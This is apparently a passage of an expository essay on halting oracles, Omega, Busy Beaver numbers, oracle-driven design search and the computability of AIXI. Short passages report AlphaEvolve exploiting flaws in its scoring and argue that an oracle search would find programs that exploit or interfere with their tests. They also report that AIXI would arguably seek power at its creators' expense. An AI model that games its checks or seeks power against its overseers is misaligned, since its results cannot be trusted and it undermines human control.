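The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number in the 1970s that does the same for all programs at once. It requires a programming language whose programs are self-delimiting, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another, so a computer reading one bit at a time always knows when it has reached the end. Omega is the probability that a program halts if a coin flip decides each of its bits. A particular program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L), so

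Ω = the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that halt.

If the binary digits of Omega began 0.101, Omega would be between 5/8 and 6/8. Someone who knew these three bits could run every program side by side, starting new ones as they went, and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped. The total would eventually reach 5/8. Any program of three bits or fewer still running then would never stop, because stopping would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to 6/8 or more, which is greater than Omega. In the same way, the first n bits of Omega are enough to determine which programs of up to n bits halt.

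Omega's bits are very hard to determine. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) cites the best-known success, in which researchers used computation and proof to determine whether each program up to 84 bits long halts in one language, and so established the first 64 bits of that language's Omega. Chaitin proved that if a program can list a theory's theorems, and the theory proves only true statements about Omega, then the theory can determine only finitely many of Omega's bits. The limit is roughly the length of that program in bits, plus a constant that depends on the language.

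The reason is easiest to see for the opening bits. Suppose a theory proved the values of the first n bits of Omega, where n is much larger than the length of the program that lists the theory's theorems. A short program could then search the theorems until it found those n bits, use them to identify every program up to n bits long that halts, and print a number larger than any of those programs prints. But this program also halts and is shorter than n bits, so it would have to print a number larger than its own output. Stronger axioms can yield more bits, but only if they contain about that much more information.

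In 2000, the logician Robert Solovay took this to its extreme by constructing a programming language for which ZFC, if it is sound, cannot determine a single bit of Omega. This is compatible with the 64 known bits because each language has its own Omega, and Solovay designed his language with ZFC in mind.

### Why an oracle is worth more than the number

A civilization that received the correct value of BB(n), or the first thousand bits of Omega, would have much less than one with an oracle, because getting an answer from the number would require a computation too long for anyone to finish.

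*27-state Turing machine and Goldbach's conjecture* (Yijun Leng, 2024) reports a verification in Lean that a certain 27-state machine halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Knowing BB(27) would therefore be enough to decide the conjecture. BusyBeaverWiki lists a preprint by Joseph Shunia with a 120-state machine that would let BB(120) do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. But if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the only general way to learn this from BB(27) is to run the machine for BB(27) steps, and even BB(6) steps are too many to run. The largest Busy Beaver number anyone can use in this way is BB(5), which is about 47 million, and a computer can run a five-state machine for that many steps almost at once.

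Shortcuts don't make it practical to run Antihydra for BB(6) steps. Its rules let a computer skip ahead, with each application covering about 2.25 times as many steps as the last, so the number of applications needed is proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. Taking the logarithm of a tower of powers removes only one level, which makes no practical difference for a tower the size of BB(6). A compact notation such as 2↑↑↑5 makes an upper bound easy to store but doesn't shorten the run.

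By contrast, the first thousand bits of Omega fit in a short paragraph and settle whether an immense number of programs halt. However, *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* points out that the time needed to extract the answers grows faster than any computable function of the number of bits. A mistake in the bits would also be hard to notice. If the stated value is too high, the total contributed by halting programs never reaches it and the run never ends. A value that is too low may end the run early, leading users to conclude wrongly that some programs never halt.

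The owner of a halting oracle can find the bits of Omega with one query per bit. For the first bit, the owner takes a program that adds up the probabilities of halting programs and stops if the total passes 1/2, and asks the oracle whether that program ever stops. Later bits take similar queries. But the owner has little reason to want Omega, because they can ask the oracle about any program directly, without the long computation needed to get the answer from Omega.

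## Optimization and design with a halting oracle

In the blog post *The NP genie*, Aaronson asks which program's halting would be most useful for civilization to know about, and whether a halting oracle could help solve global warming or cure cancer. A single yes or no only helps someone who is already choosing between two courses of action. But someone who can ask many questions can get complete designs, provided a program can test whether a design works.

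### From yes-or-no answers to a full design

A string of bits can describe a route, a molecule or a machine, so the owner of a halting oracle can find a working design one bit at a time, as it would find a proof. It replaces the program that checks proofs with one that tests designs. Finding a 1,000-bit design among the 2^1000 possible strings takes 1,001 queries, one to learn whether any design passes the test and one for each bit. Computer scientists have studied this method since the 1970s, when Schnorr and then Meyer and Paterson worked out the property of search problems it relies on, according to *The Power of Self-Reducibility* (2019).

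Suppose a van has to leave a depot, visit four towns and return by the shortest route. The distances in kilometres are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| A | | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | | | 6 | 4 |
| C | | | | 8 |

Visiting the towns in alphabetical order takes 35 km. Every route has five legs of at least 2 km, so the shortest is between 10 and 35 km. The owner writes a program that goes through all 24 orders and stops only if it finds a route of at most 22 km. The oracle reports that it stops. The owner repeats this with limits of 16, 19, 18 and 17 km, and the oracle reports that the program stops for 19 and 18 but not for 16 or 17, so the shortest route is 18 km.

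Next it asks whether an 18 km route starts with A (no) or B (yes). It then asks whether the stop after B can be A (no) or C (no), so that stop must be D. After D it tries A (yes), which leaves C for last. It has found the route B, D, A, C in ten queries.

Four towns have only 24 possible orders, which would be easier to try by hand, but 60 towns have about 8 × 10^81, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once the oracle's owner knows the length of the shortest route, 297 queries are enough to find the route if each one halves the list of candidates for the next stop. Existing programs solve many routing problems of this size without trying every order, so the oracle would help most with problems where nobody knows a faster method than trying every option.

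### What a fast enough ordinary computer could also do

The routing problem is computable, so the oracle only saves time. It can speed up any computation that is certain to finish, using one query per bit of the result.

Many design and scheduling problems are *NP-complete*. Their solutions are easy to check, and a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving all of them. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson argues that such a method would do more than improve airline schedules. He cites a 1956 letter in which Gödel wrote that it would let machines replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. Aaronson adds that such a method could find the smallest circuit that outputs a table of stock prices or the human genome. That circuit would have to exploit patterns in the data, so it might also help predict what comes next.

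Perfect chess seems to be harder than NP-complete search, because a winning strategy has to cover every possible reply and is too long to check. A halting oracle would remove this difference in difficulty. Two queries would settle whether White can force a win, a draw or neither. In a position with up to 32 legal moves, five more would find a best move.

This may matter most in chemistry. A Turing machine can simulate molecules, but accurate simulations quickly take too long to run as the molecules get larger. An oracle's owner could search all molecules of up to 200 atoms for one that speeds up a particular reaction, without simulating any of them.

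An ordinary computer could do all this, but only if it were far faster than physics seems likely to allow.

### What only an oracle could do

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a data set is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Andrei Kolmogorov, a founder of the theory, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, which is little for a text as long as *War and Peace*.

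No program can compute, for every data set, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If one could, a program a few thousand bits long could find and print the first string whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. This is a contradiction, because that string would then have a program only a few thousand bits long.

*Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) explains how to use a halting oracle to compute the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The method is to go through all programs in order of length, ask the oracle whether each one halts, and run those that do until one prints the data. Some of these programs would take far too long to finish, so it is better to ask the oracle whether any program of at most k bits prints the data. For a one-megabyte file, a binary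 search on k finds the exact length in 23 queries, and one more query for each bit of the program then recovers the program.

Without an oracle, people can only approach the length of the shortest program that outputs a string from above, by running short programs for a while and keeping the shortest that has worked so far. According to *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), this estimate eventually reaches the true value, but for any time limit and any margin of error, it is still off by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

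Planning can also be uncomputable, even in a warehouse with only two piles that can grow without limit, where workers add or remove one item at a time and the rules depend on whether a pile is empty. The piles act as counters, and Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters can simulate any Turing machine, so no program can always tell whether the workers can reach a given goal. A halting oracle could, and the bit-by-bit method would then find the shortest plan. Goals about an infinite future, such as using a certain loading bay infinitely often, can require a stronger oracle.

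The warehouse problem becomes computable once it has a deadline. *Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) describes the general pattern. For example, if a program may choose between several next steps, no algorithm can always tell whether some series of choices makes it halt. Deciding whether some series makes it halt within n steps is computable, but NP-complete.

In practice, speed would probably matter more for design than the ability to compute uncomputable functions. A civilization with finite time and materials can only use plans it can finish and machines it can build, so it can limit every search without losing anything it could use. For example, the shortest program for a data set may run too long to be useful, but the shortest one that finishes within a trillion steps is computable. A device that solved very large NP-complete problems quickly would therefore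 provide most of the benefit for design, and it wouldn't have to be a hypercomputer.

The oracle would still have the practical advantage that its owner wouldn't have to choose the limits. A failed search for designs of up to 1,000 bits doesn't rule out a design of 2,000 bits. With an oracle, people could learn that no design of any size passes the test and stop looking.

### Stating the goal

The oracle finds something that passes the test, so the test has to capture what people want. Tests used in current program search sometimes fail to do this. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs and a scoring program to select which versions to keep. It sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring instead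 of solving the problem. For example, if a candidate had to be positive everywhere but the scoring program checked only selected points, it could pass by being positive at those points alone.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry and reports that the slowest part of the project was revising the test cases and scoring until they matched the mathematical goal.

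A halting oracle would make this problem worse. AlphaEvolve finds a flaw in the scoring only if it happens to try the right program. Asking an oracle for the shortest program that passes a set of tests will produce one that exploits a flaw whenever that takes fewer bits than doing the intended task. If the tests are few, the shortest program may be a table of the expected answers. If a candidate can interfere with the program that tests it, the shortest passing program may do so.

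The oracle would also make it easier to improve a test, because the owner could add a requirement as soon as it noticed a bad result and ask again. The owner could also ask in advance whether any design passes the test but breaks some further rule, though somebody would still have to think of that rule.

Human judgement is a poor substitute for a precise test of a plan. Commenting on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz pointed out that the plans that would solve climate change are not the same as those people would expect to solve it, so an oracle searching for a convincing plan might find a very persuasive bad one. As a partial remedy, he suggested also asking whether any argument exists that would convince people the plan is bad. Putting either question to a halting oracle would require a program that predicts what convinces people, and nobody knows how to write one.

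### Modelling, building and paying for queries

The owner also needs a model of the environment the design has to work in. Scientists know the laws that govern molecules well enough to simulate them. A cure for cancer would require a model of the human body, including many facts about cells that only measurement can supply. For global warming, an oracle might find a better battery material, but no program can yet predict whether governments will cooperate. So the answer to Aaronson's question about these two problems seems to be that an oracle would solve the parts people can already write down as a test.

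Someone still has to build the design and check that it works. Another commenter, the neuroscientist Lou Scheffer, estimated that a source of checkable answers would advance science by only about 50 years, because checking an answer takes much of the technology needed to find it. In 1900 such a source could have described the structure of DNA, but confirming the description required X-ray crystallography, which began in 1912. Scheffer expected the greatest benefit where the search is huge and the check is simple. Archaeologists, for example, would need only a shovel to check a predicted site. His estimate is a guess, and it applies less well to a civilization that already has advanced laboratories, but his point about checking seems right.

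Queries may also be slow. A one-megabyte design takes about 8 million of them, which is three months at one per second but 8 million years at one per year. An owner with many oracles could ask for all the bits at once, because each question can ask for one bit of the first working design that a fixed search finds. *BQP, meet NP* (2024) describes how to use far fewer queries with oracles that answer questions about NP problems. A quantum computer that can put a superposition of questions to such an oracle needs only one query to find a solution if there is exactly one, and about log n queries to find an n-bit solution otherwise. The single-query method would also work with a halting oracle that accepted superpositions, since the first design found is always unique.

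Errors add up too. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting a thousand right in a row is 37%.

### Proposals and warnings from forum discussions

In the LessWrong discussion *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, forum members considered how they would use a fast method for NP-complete problems, of which 3-SAT is a standard example. Some would have made money from better predictions. Others pointed out that if several traders had the method, the predictable patterns in market prices would soon disappear.

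One proposal was to search for short phrases that a simulated human would judge to be insights into a hard problem. A critic replied that many of the phrases would be "mindhacks", which exploit weaknesses in the simulated person's judgement, and that the risk would grow with the problem's difficulty. The proposer suggested keeping the phrases short, showing a team the best 100,000 in random order, and combining results from several simulated people. These precautions would make one bad phrase less likely to mislead everybody, but they wouldn't help against a weakness that all humans share.

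People have also worried that a search through all programs might create minds that suffer, since some programs may simulate conscious beings. An oracle would raise this problem if it ran the programs very quickly, but might not if it got its answers some other way.

The participants in the 3-SAT discussion also considered using the method to build an AI. It would search for a small model that reproduces its observations within a set number of steps, then for a series of actions that, according to the model, is likely to bring about a chosen outcome. One participant objected that nobody can define intelligence precisely enough to ask for it. The proposer replied that a system that could find good models and plans would act intelligently without that definition, which seems correct. But someone would still have to define the outcome, so the proposer expected the method to make dangerous AI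 much easier to build without helping as much with safe AI. Without the limits on size and time, this design comes close to AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined.

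## What it would take to run AIXI

Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical account of how an agent should act in a world it knows nothing about. It combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions by looking ahead. No ordinary computer, however fast, can run either part exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats this as the main difficulty with AIXI, and a halting oracle would remove most of it.

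### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff's idea was that data are likely in advance if short programs produce them. Take a universal machine U that reads its program one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has printed, and let a coin flip decide each bit of the program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that make U print x

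Here |p| is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−|p|) is the probability of p, as in the definition of Omega. A program p counts as soon as it makes U print x, whatever U prints afterwards, and longer programs that begin with p don't count separately.

Fair coin flips would produce a given string of a million alternating 0s and 1s with probability 2^(−1,000,000). If a 100-bit program prints the string, M gives it a probability of at least 2^(−100). After a string x, the probability M gives to the next bit being a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

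Whether M(x) is greater than q is a Σ1 question. As with the bits of Omega, the owner of a halting oracle can ask whether a running total ever passes q, but here the total is over programs that print x, not programs that halt. The owner starts with q = 1/2, and each answer halves the range in which M(x) can lie, so twenty answers narrow it to less than a millionth (1/2^20).

For long strings, M(x) is usually far below a millionth, so those twenty answers would show only that it is tiny. The owner should first find its rough size by comparing it with 2^(−1), 2^(−2), 2^(−4), 2^(−8) and so on, then halving the remaining range of exponents. For a value near 2^(−100) this takes 14 queries, and twenty more give M(x) to one part in a million of its value. Predicting the next bit takes two such numbers, or about 70 queries.

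An ordinary computer can run the same sum, and its total will rise towards M(x). The prediction, M(x1)/M(x), is harder to approximate because the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) both keep rising, so their ratio can rise or fall. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the prediction is limit-computable but that no program can approach it only from below.

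### From prediction to action

AIXI acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are programs that respond to actions, and each such program ν ("nu") describes a possible world. AIXI combines them into one mixture, ξ ("xi"):

ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = the sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(percepts ‖ actions)

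In this formula ν(percepts ‖ actions) is the probability that world ν produces those percepts if the agent takes those actions, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν. Simple worlds therefore get the most weight. The value of taking action a after a history h of t − 1 steps is

Q(h, a) = the sum over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ · r + the highest Q(hae, b) for any next action b]

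where r is the reward in e, hae is the history extended by a and e, and γₜ is the weight that the agent gives to a reward at step t. These weights must have a finite total, so rewards in the far future count for little. AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts this more briefly: AIXI is the optimal policy in the mixture ξ.

### How strong an oracle AIXI needs

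Leike and Hutter, in their paper on AIXI's computability, worked out how strong an oracle is enough to run several versions of the agent. The formula above defines value *recursively*, while Hutter's original definition was *iterative*. An agent is "within ε of optimal" if its expected reward is never more than a chosen margin ε below the best possible.

| Version of the agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
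|---|---|---|
| AIXI, recursive definition | Δ3: second-level oracle | Δ2: halting oracle |
| AIXI, iterative definition, fixed lifetime | Δ3: second-level oracle | Δ2: halting oracle |
| AIXI, iterative definition, infinite future | Δ4: third-level oracle | Δ3: second-level oracle |
| An agent that already knows its computable world | Δ2: halting oracle | Δ1: ordinary computer |

Exact optimality requires an oracle one level higher than near-optimality does, because actions can tie. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0.7. A halting oracle lets an agent calculate both values to a million decimal places and find no difference, but a difference might still appear in the next place. "The two values agree to every precision" is a Π2 statement, so a second-level oracle can settle it. An agent that accepts a small loss can instead calculate each value precisely enough and take the highest.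 If it picks the wrong action, the right one was only slightly better. Leike and Hutter add that the accepted loss can shrink over time at any computable rate, so a near-optimal agent gives up very little.

The other extra level comes from worlds that end. Some of the programs in the mixture eventually stop responding, and no algorithm can remove them all. The iterative definition calculates the expected reward over the first m steps, counting only histories that last that long, and then lets m grow without limit. In effect, it assumes that the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, and then the world ends. The other gives a tiny reward, and then the world continues forever with no further reward. The iterative agent takes the tiny reward because it doesn't count the reward of 1, which belongs to a history that ends. The recursive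 agent counts rewards when they arrive, so it takes the reward of 1.

The iterative rule is also harder to compute, because it depends on which programs keep responding forever. A program does this if, for every step, there is a time by which it has responded, which is a Π2 condition. For some universal machines, Leike and Hutter proved that a halting oracle isn't enough to compute even a near-optimal iterative agent with an infinite future.

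The oracles in the table are sufficient, but for the exact recursive version, nobody has shown that AIXI itself needs a second-level oracle. Leike and Hutter did find particular worlds in which the optimal agent needs one. They also proved that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine defines it, so some oracle is necessary.

Their proof for the recursive version also suggests a way to make each decision with few queries. A program can estimate an action's value from below by taking in more worlds and more future steps, and the estimate never falls because no reward is negative. The calculation omits division by the probability of the history so far, which is the same for every action. One query can therefore determine whether the value is greater than q. With ten possible actions, a decision to within about a millionth takes some 200 queries, plus a few dozen to find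 the right scale.

It remains unclear what the missing probability means when a program stops responding. It is usually read as the probability that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that reading it as ignorance about what comes next is equally natural. The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction first. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If ending means death, always taking action 1 has a value of 1 and always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If ending means ignorance, their pessimistic rule assumes the worst possible reward from then on, which is 1 in this example, and the value of always taking action 2 rises to 4/3.

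The two readings agree if rewards are never negative and can be zero. If every reward is negative, an agent that treats the end of the interaction as death would do best to end it as soon as it can. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death.

### What the agent could do

If a program of L bits generates the data, a predictor that always predicts whichever next bit M makes more likely will make at most L errors, however long the data continue. Each time it is wrong, the bit that came up had at most half the probability, so M of the data so far falls by at least half. But M can never fall below 2^(−L), because the true program always contributes that much. If the data come from a computable random process, the probabilities M assigns to the next bit converge to the true ones.

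In any computable world, AIXI's estimate of how much reward its policy will bring converges to the truth while it follows that policy. It therefore needs much less from its owner than the searches in the previous section, which could only test designs against a model that somebody had written down. AIXI would build its own model from what it observes, whether it faced a card game with unknown rules or a chemical plant.

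The last row of the table shows that in a computable world the oracle is needed only for learning. If somebody already knows the program that governs such a world, an ordinary computer can find a plan within ε of optimal, although the search may take far too long.

*From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds with the weights in ξ. In a particular world, another agent may do better.

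The owner would still have to supply the rewards, which is a worse version of the problem of stating a goal. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. They therefore extend the theory to agents that pursue other goals, but some goals have no best plan for an oracle to find. For example, if an agent may act only once, and acting at step t has value 1 − 1/t, then waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever has value 0.

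### The choice of universal machine

M and ξ depend on which universal machine defines program length. This hardly matters for prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such bound holds for AIXI. Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*.

1. Pick any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever.

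2. Define a world that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ while the agent follows this policy, and pays nothing forever once the agent departs from it.

3. Choose a universal machine that gives this world about 99% of the weight.

AIXI now expects at most 1% of the maximum reward if it departs from the policy, so it keeps pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than 1% from doing so. No evidence can change this expectation, because the punishing world and the ordinary mixture look identical until AIXI departs from the policy. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent that never pulls the right lever never learns what that lever does.

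AIXI can therefore do very badly. With an unlucky choice of machine, it might predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by a weighted average of expected reward over all computable worlds. By this measure, AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum when a suitable machine sets them.

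Defenders can reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The dogmatic machine may pass the obvious test, which is whether short programs can translate between it and a standard machine. With the 1% threshold, a program written for the standard machine needs only 7 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Translating the other way takes about as many bits as describing the standard machine and the policy, which is few if the policy is simple. Somebody also has to choose the standard machine.

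*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defends Solomonoff's method differently, by deriving it from four demands on an agent's behaviour. The agent must predict by choosing a program, its choices between bets must be consistent, its initial preferences between programs must depend only on their length and on what is at stake, and it must not change its choice when new data agree with that choice. AIXI follows from extended versions of these principles. But the third principle also depends on the machine. In the paper's example, a box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of 1/2, while a code with one letter for each object gives it 1/3.

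A civilization that measured program length in an ordinary programming language would probably avoid the dogmatic prior, though no theorem supports this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as the theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but accepts that AIXI with a bad prior may never come to act optimally.

### Exploration

Even with a sensible choice of universal Turing machine, AIXI may explore too little. Later rewards count for less, so it has to start collecting rewards early, before it has learned much. Laurent Orseau proved that in some computable worlds AIXI never comes to act as well as an agent that already knows how that world works.

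One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds phases of exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable world, whichever universal machine defines the agent. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version, so a halting oracle is enough to run it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampling agent picks a world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again.

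A guarantee that an agent will eventually act optimally is weak, because an agent caught in an inescapable trap where no action earns any reward is already acting optimally. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike showed that if the agent can always recover from its mistakes, Thompson sampling's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. A civilization can't recover from its own extinction, so it might reasonably prefer AIXI's caution. Leike's thesis leaves open what a good standard of optimality would be.

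### Worlds that contain an oracle

AIXI's guarantees assume that its hypotheses include the true world. Leike and Hutter call this a weak assumption, since the hypotheses include every computable world. But a civilization that can run AIXI has an oracle, so its own world is not computable.

How much this matters depends on what the oracle does. Suppose Solomonoff's predictor is given a halting oracle's answers one at a time, first whether program 1 halts, then program 2, and so on. As with the 1,023 programs discussed earlier, the first n answers follow from the number of those programs that halt, so a short program containing this number and n can print them. By the halving argument, the predictor makes at most as many errors as this program has bits. For the first million answers that is roughly 40 plus a constant, so the predictor would do well without having any correct hypothesis about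 the oracle.

If the oracle's owner used it to print the bits of Omega, the predictor would do no better than chance in the long run, because no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits. Someone else with a halting oracle could predict every bit.

Adding hypotheses in which programs can use a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because deciding whether M(x) is greater than q then means deciding whether a program with a halting oracle ever stops, and that takes a second-level oracle. An agent with that oracle is again in a world outside its own hypotheses, and each further fix of this kind moves the problem up one level. The same problem arises in a world that contains another AIXI, since AIXI isn't computable either.

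## What an oracle owner still could not compute or foresee about itself

AIXI's trouble with worlds that contain oracles comes from a more general limit. No program that uses an oracle can determine, for every program that uses the same oracle, whether that program ever stops. A civilization that can tell whether any ordinary program stops may still be unable to tell whether some of its own software stops, or to foresee some of its own decisions.

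### The halting problem with an oracle

Let A be any oracle, and let an *A-program* be a program that can query A at any step. The usual proof that no program solves the halting problem carries over almost unchanged. Suppose an A-program H could always report whether any A-program stops on any input. We can then use H to build a program q that reads a program's text, runs forever if H reports that the program stops on its own text, and stops otherwise. q makes only the queries H would make, so it is also an A-program and H must report on it. But whatever H reports about q running on its own text is wrong, so H does not exist.

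Nothing in this proof depends on what A answers. It needs only that A-programs have texts and that one A-program can run inside another.

If A is a halting oracle, a second-level oracle can decide which programs that use A will halt. But a civilization with a second-level oracle would write programs that use it, and would need a third-level oracle to decide which of those halt. The same problem recurs with every stronger oracle. Even an oracle for all the truths of arithmetic could not decide which programs that use it will halt, and that question cannot be expressed in arithmetic.

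As with ordinary programs, the limit applies to A-programs as a whole, and the owner can still settle many individual cases.

### Why this does not make hypercomputers contradictory

Some critics have argued that the same reasoning makes hypercomputers logically impossible, because a machine that solved the halting problem could be used to build q and get the contradiction. Ord and Kieu reply to two of these critics, Paolo Cotogno and Karl Svozil, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*. A contradiction arises only if a class of machines can decide halting for its own members and build q from the result, but a halting oracle decides halting only for Turing machines. The logician Philip Welch made the same objection to Cotogno in *On the possibility, or otherwise, of hypercomputation* (2005).

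Ord and Kieu compare this with a case that nobody finds paradoxical. Some programs use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, so they always finish. We can number these programs and define a function that runs program x on input x and adds 1. None of these programs computes the function, because it differs from program 1 on input 1, program 2 on input 2, and so on. An ordinary computer can calculate it.

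They then list seven abilities that no class of machines can have together:

1. Each machine in the class has a code that the machines can take as input.
2. The machines can recognise which inputs are such codes.
3. They can tell whether a machine runs forever on its own code.
4. They can work out the result when it doesn't.
5. They can turn any result into a different one.
6. They can choose what to do next according to a result.
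7. They can pass one machine's result to another for further work.

Every kind of machine that Ord and Kieu examine lacks at least one of these:

| Machines | What they cannot do |
|---|---|
| Turing machines | tell whether each machine runs forever on its own code |
| Programs with only fixed loops | work out each program's result on its own code |
| Accelerating computers | pass results on for further work |
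| Ordinary programs with an accelerating computer as oracle | tell whether each such program runs forever on its own code |
| Infinite-time Turing machines | tell whether each machine runs forever on its own code |
| Siegelmann's networks with infinitely precise connections | give every network a code, as there are more networks than inputs |

The accelerating computer comes closest to a paradox. By an outside clock it always finishes, so its own halting problem is trivial, and it can simulate any other accelerating computer. It avoids contradiction because it can change its answer only once, so it cannot produce the opposite of every result. Attaching an ordinary computer to reverse the output removes that restriction, but the combined system is a more powerful kind of machine and cannot solve its own halting problem.

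Cotogno also objected that infinite-time machines avoid paradox only by convention, since a square that keeps switching between 0 and 1 is defined to show 1. Ord and Kieu reply that a machine using the opposite rule, if it can decide arithmetic, gives the same answers.

Cotogno has also argued that uncomputability is a consequence of how much a consistent programming system can express, not a barrier that someone might break. He is right that the limit comes with expressive power. Programs with only fixed loops always halt, but no such program can run all the others. Still, a halting oracle would add something, because it would settle Goldbach's conjecture even though its owner could not settle every question about programs that use it. Cotogno also objects that positing an oracle merely assumes the answer. This objection is stronger, as a reminder that defining an oracle doesn't provide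 a device.

### An agent that does the opposite

The same construction limits forecasting, and the simplest case needs no computer. Suppose a toy car stops at a junction in front of a screen. A forecaster displays "left" or "right", and a circuit makes the car turn the other way. No displayed forecast can be correct, however powerful the forecaster is.

The forecaster may know exactly what the car will do. If it intends to display "left", it can privately conclude that the car will turn right. But it can't display that conclusion, because the car would then turn left. A halting oracle doesn't remove this limit. It can answer "Would the car turn left if the screen showed 'right'?" because that question is about an ordinary program. But if the screen shows the oracle's own answer, "Which way will the car turn?" is a question about a system that includes the oracle, and no answer the oracle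 gives will be right.

Most agents that see a forecast of their own behavior are easier to predict than one that always defies it. An agent with two options can respond to the forecast in four ways: always go left, always go right, follow the forecast, or do the opposite. Only the last response makes every forecast wrong. Even then, a forecaster that may give probabilities can sometimes be correct if the agent acts at random in borderline cases.

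### No predictor can learn every pattern

In 1963, Putnam used a contrarian sequence to argue that there can be no best possible learning machine. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly past observations support a prediction. Putnam required that the formula's predictions be computable. He also required that, if a program can generate the data, the probability the formula gives to the correct next observation should eventually rise above one half and stay there.

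No predictor whose probabilities a program can calculate will learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate. For any such predictor, another program can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s by calculating, at each step, the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, then writing 0 if this is more than one half and 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

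For example, a predictor might estimate the probability that the next bit is 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The sequence that defeats it has a 0 whenever this estimate is above 1/2 and a 1 otherwise. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. That raises the estimate to 2/3, so the next bit is 0, which returns the estimate to 1/2. The sequence therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever, an obvious pattern that this predictor never learns. A better predictor would learn it, but the same rule would produce a different sequence that defeats that predictor.

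Putnam thought scientists escape his diagonal argument because they use whichever theories people happen to propose and keep the first one that fits the data. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) builds on earlier work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues to reply that this implicitly assumes an oracle. No program can list all computable patterns without including some programs that never finish, so a supply of theories that is sure to contain every computable pattern must be uncomputable. A formula that weighs hypotheses could draw on the same supply, so Putnam's scientists have no advantage over it.

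Solomonoff's predictor meets the first requirement by giving up the second. As Sterkenburg explains, the method widens the class of probability assignments to include those that a program can only approach from below. The contrarian recipe fails in this wider class because it has nothing to reverse when a calculation never settles. One member of the class, the Solomonoff prior, does nearly as well as any other, which raised the hope that it was the best of all possible learning machines.

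But the prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and Leike and Hutter showed that it is only limit-computable. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's argument applies again. A civilization with a halting oracle could build a sequence that the predictor fails on. It would calculate Solomonoff's probability that the next bit is 1 to within half a percentage point, write 0 if the estimate is above 50% and 1 otherwise, and repeat. The predictor never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 50.5%, although another program with the same oracle can predict every bit by repeating the construction. As with AIXI, adding such sequences to the hypotheses only moves the problem up to the next level of oracle.

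This matters less for a civilization that has no oracle and lives in a computable world, where Solomonoff's predictor still learns every pattern. But it does refute the claim that the predictor is the best method in every world, including worlds where its users could run it.

### Two forecasters cannot both be infallible

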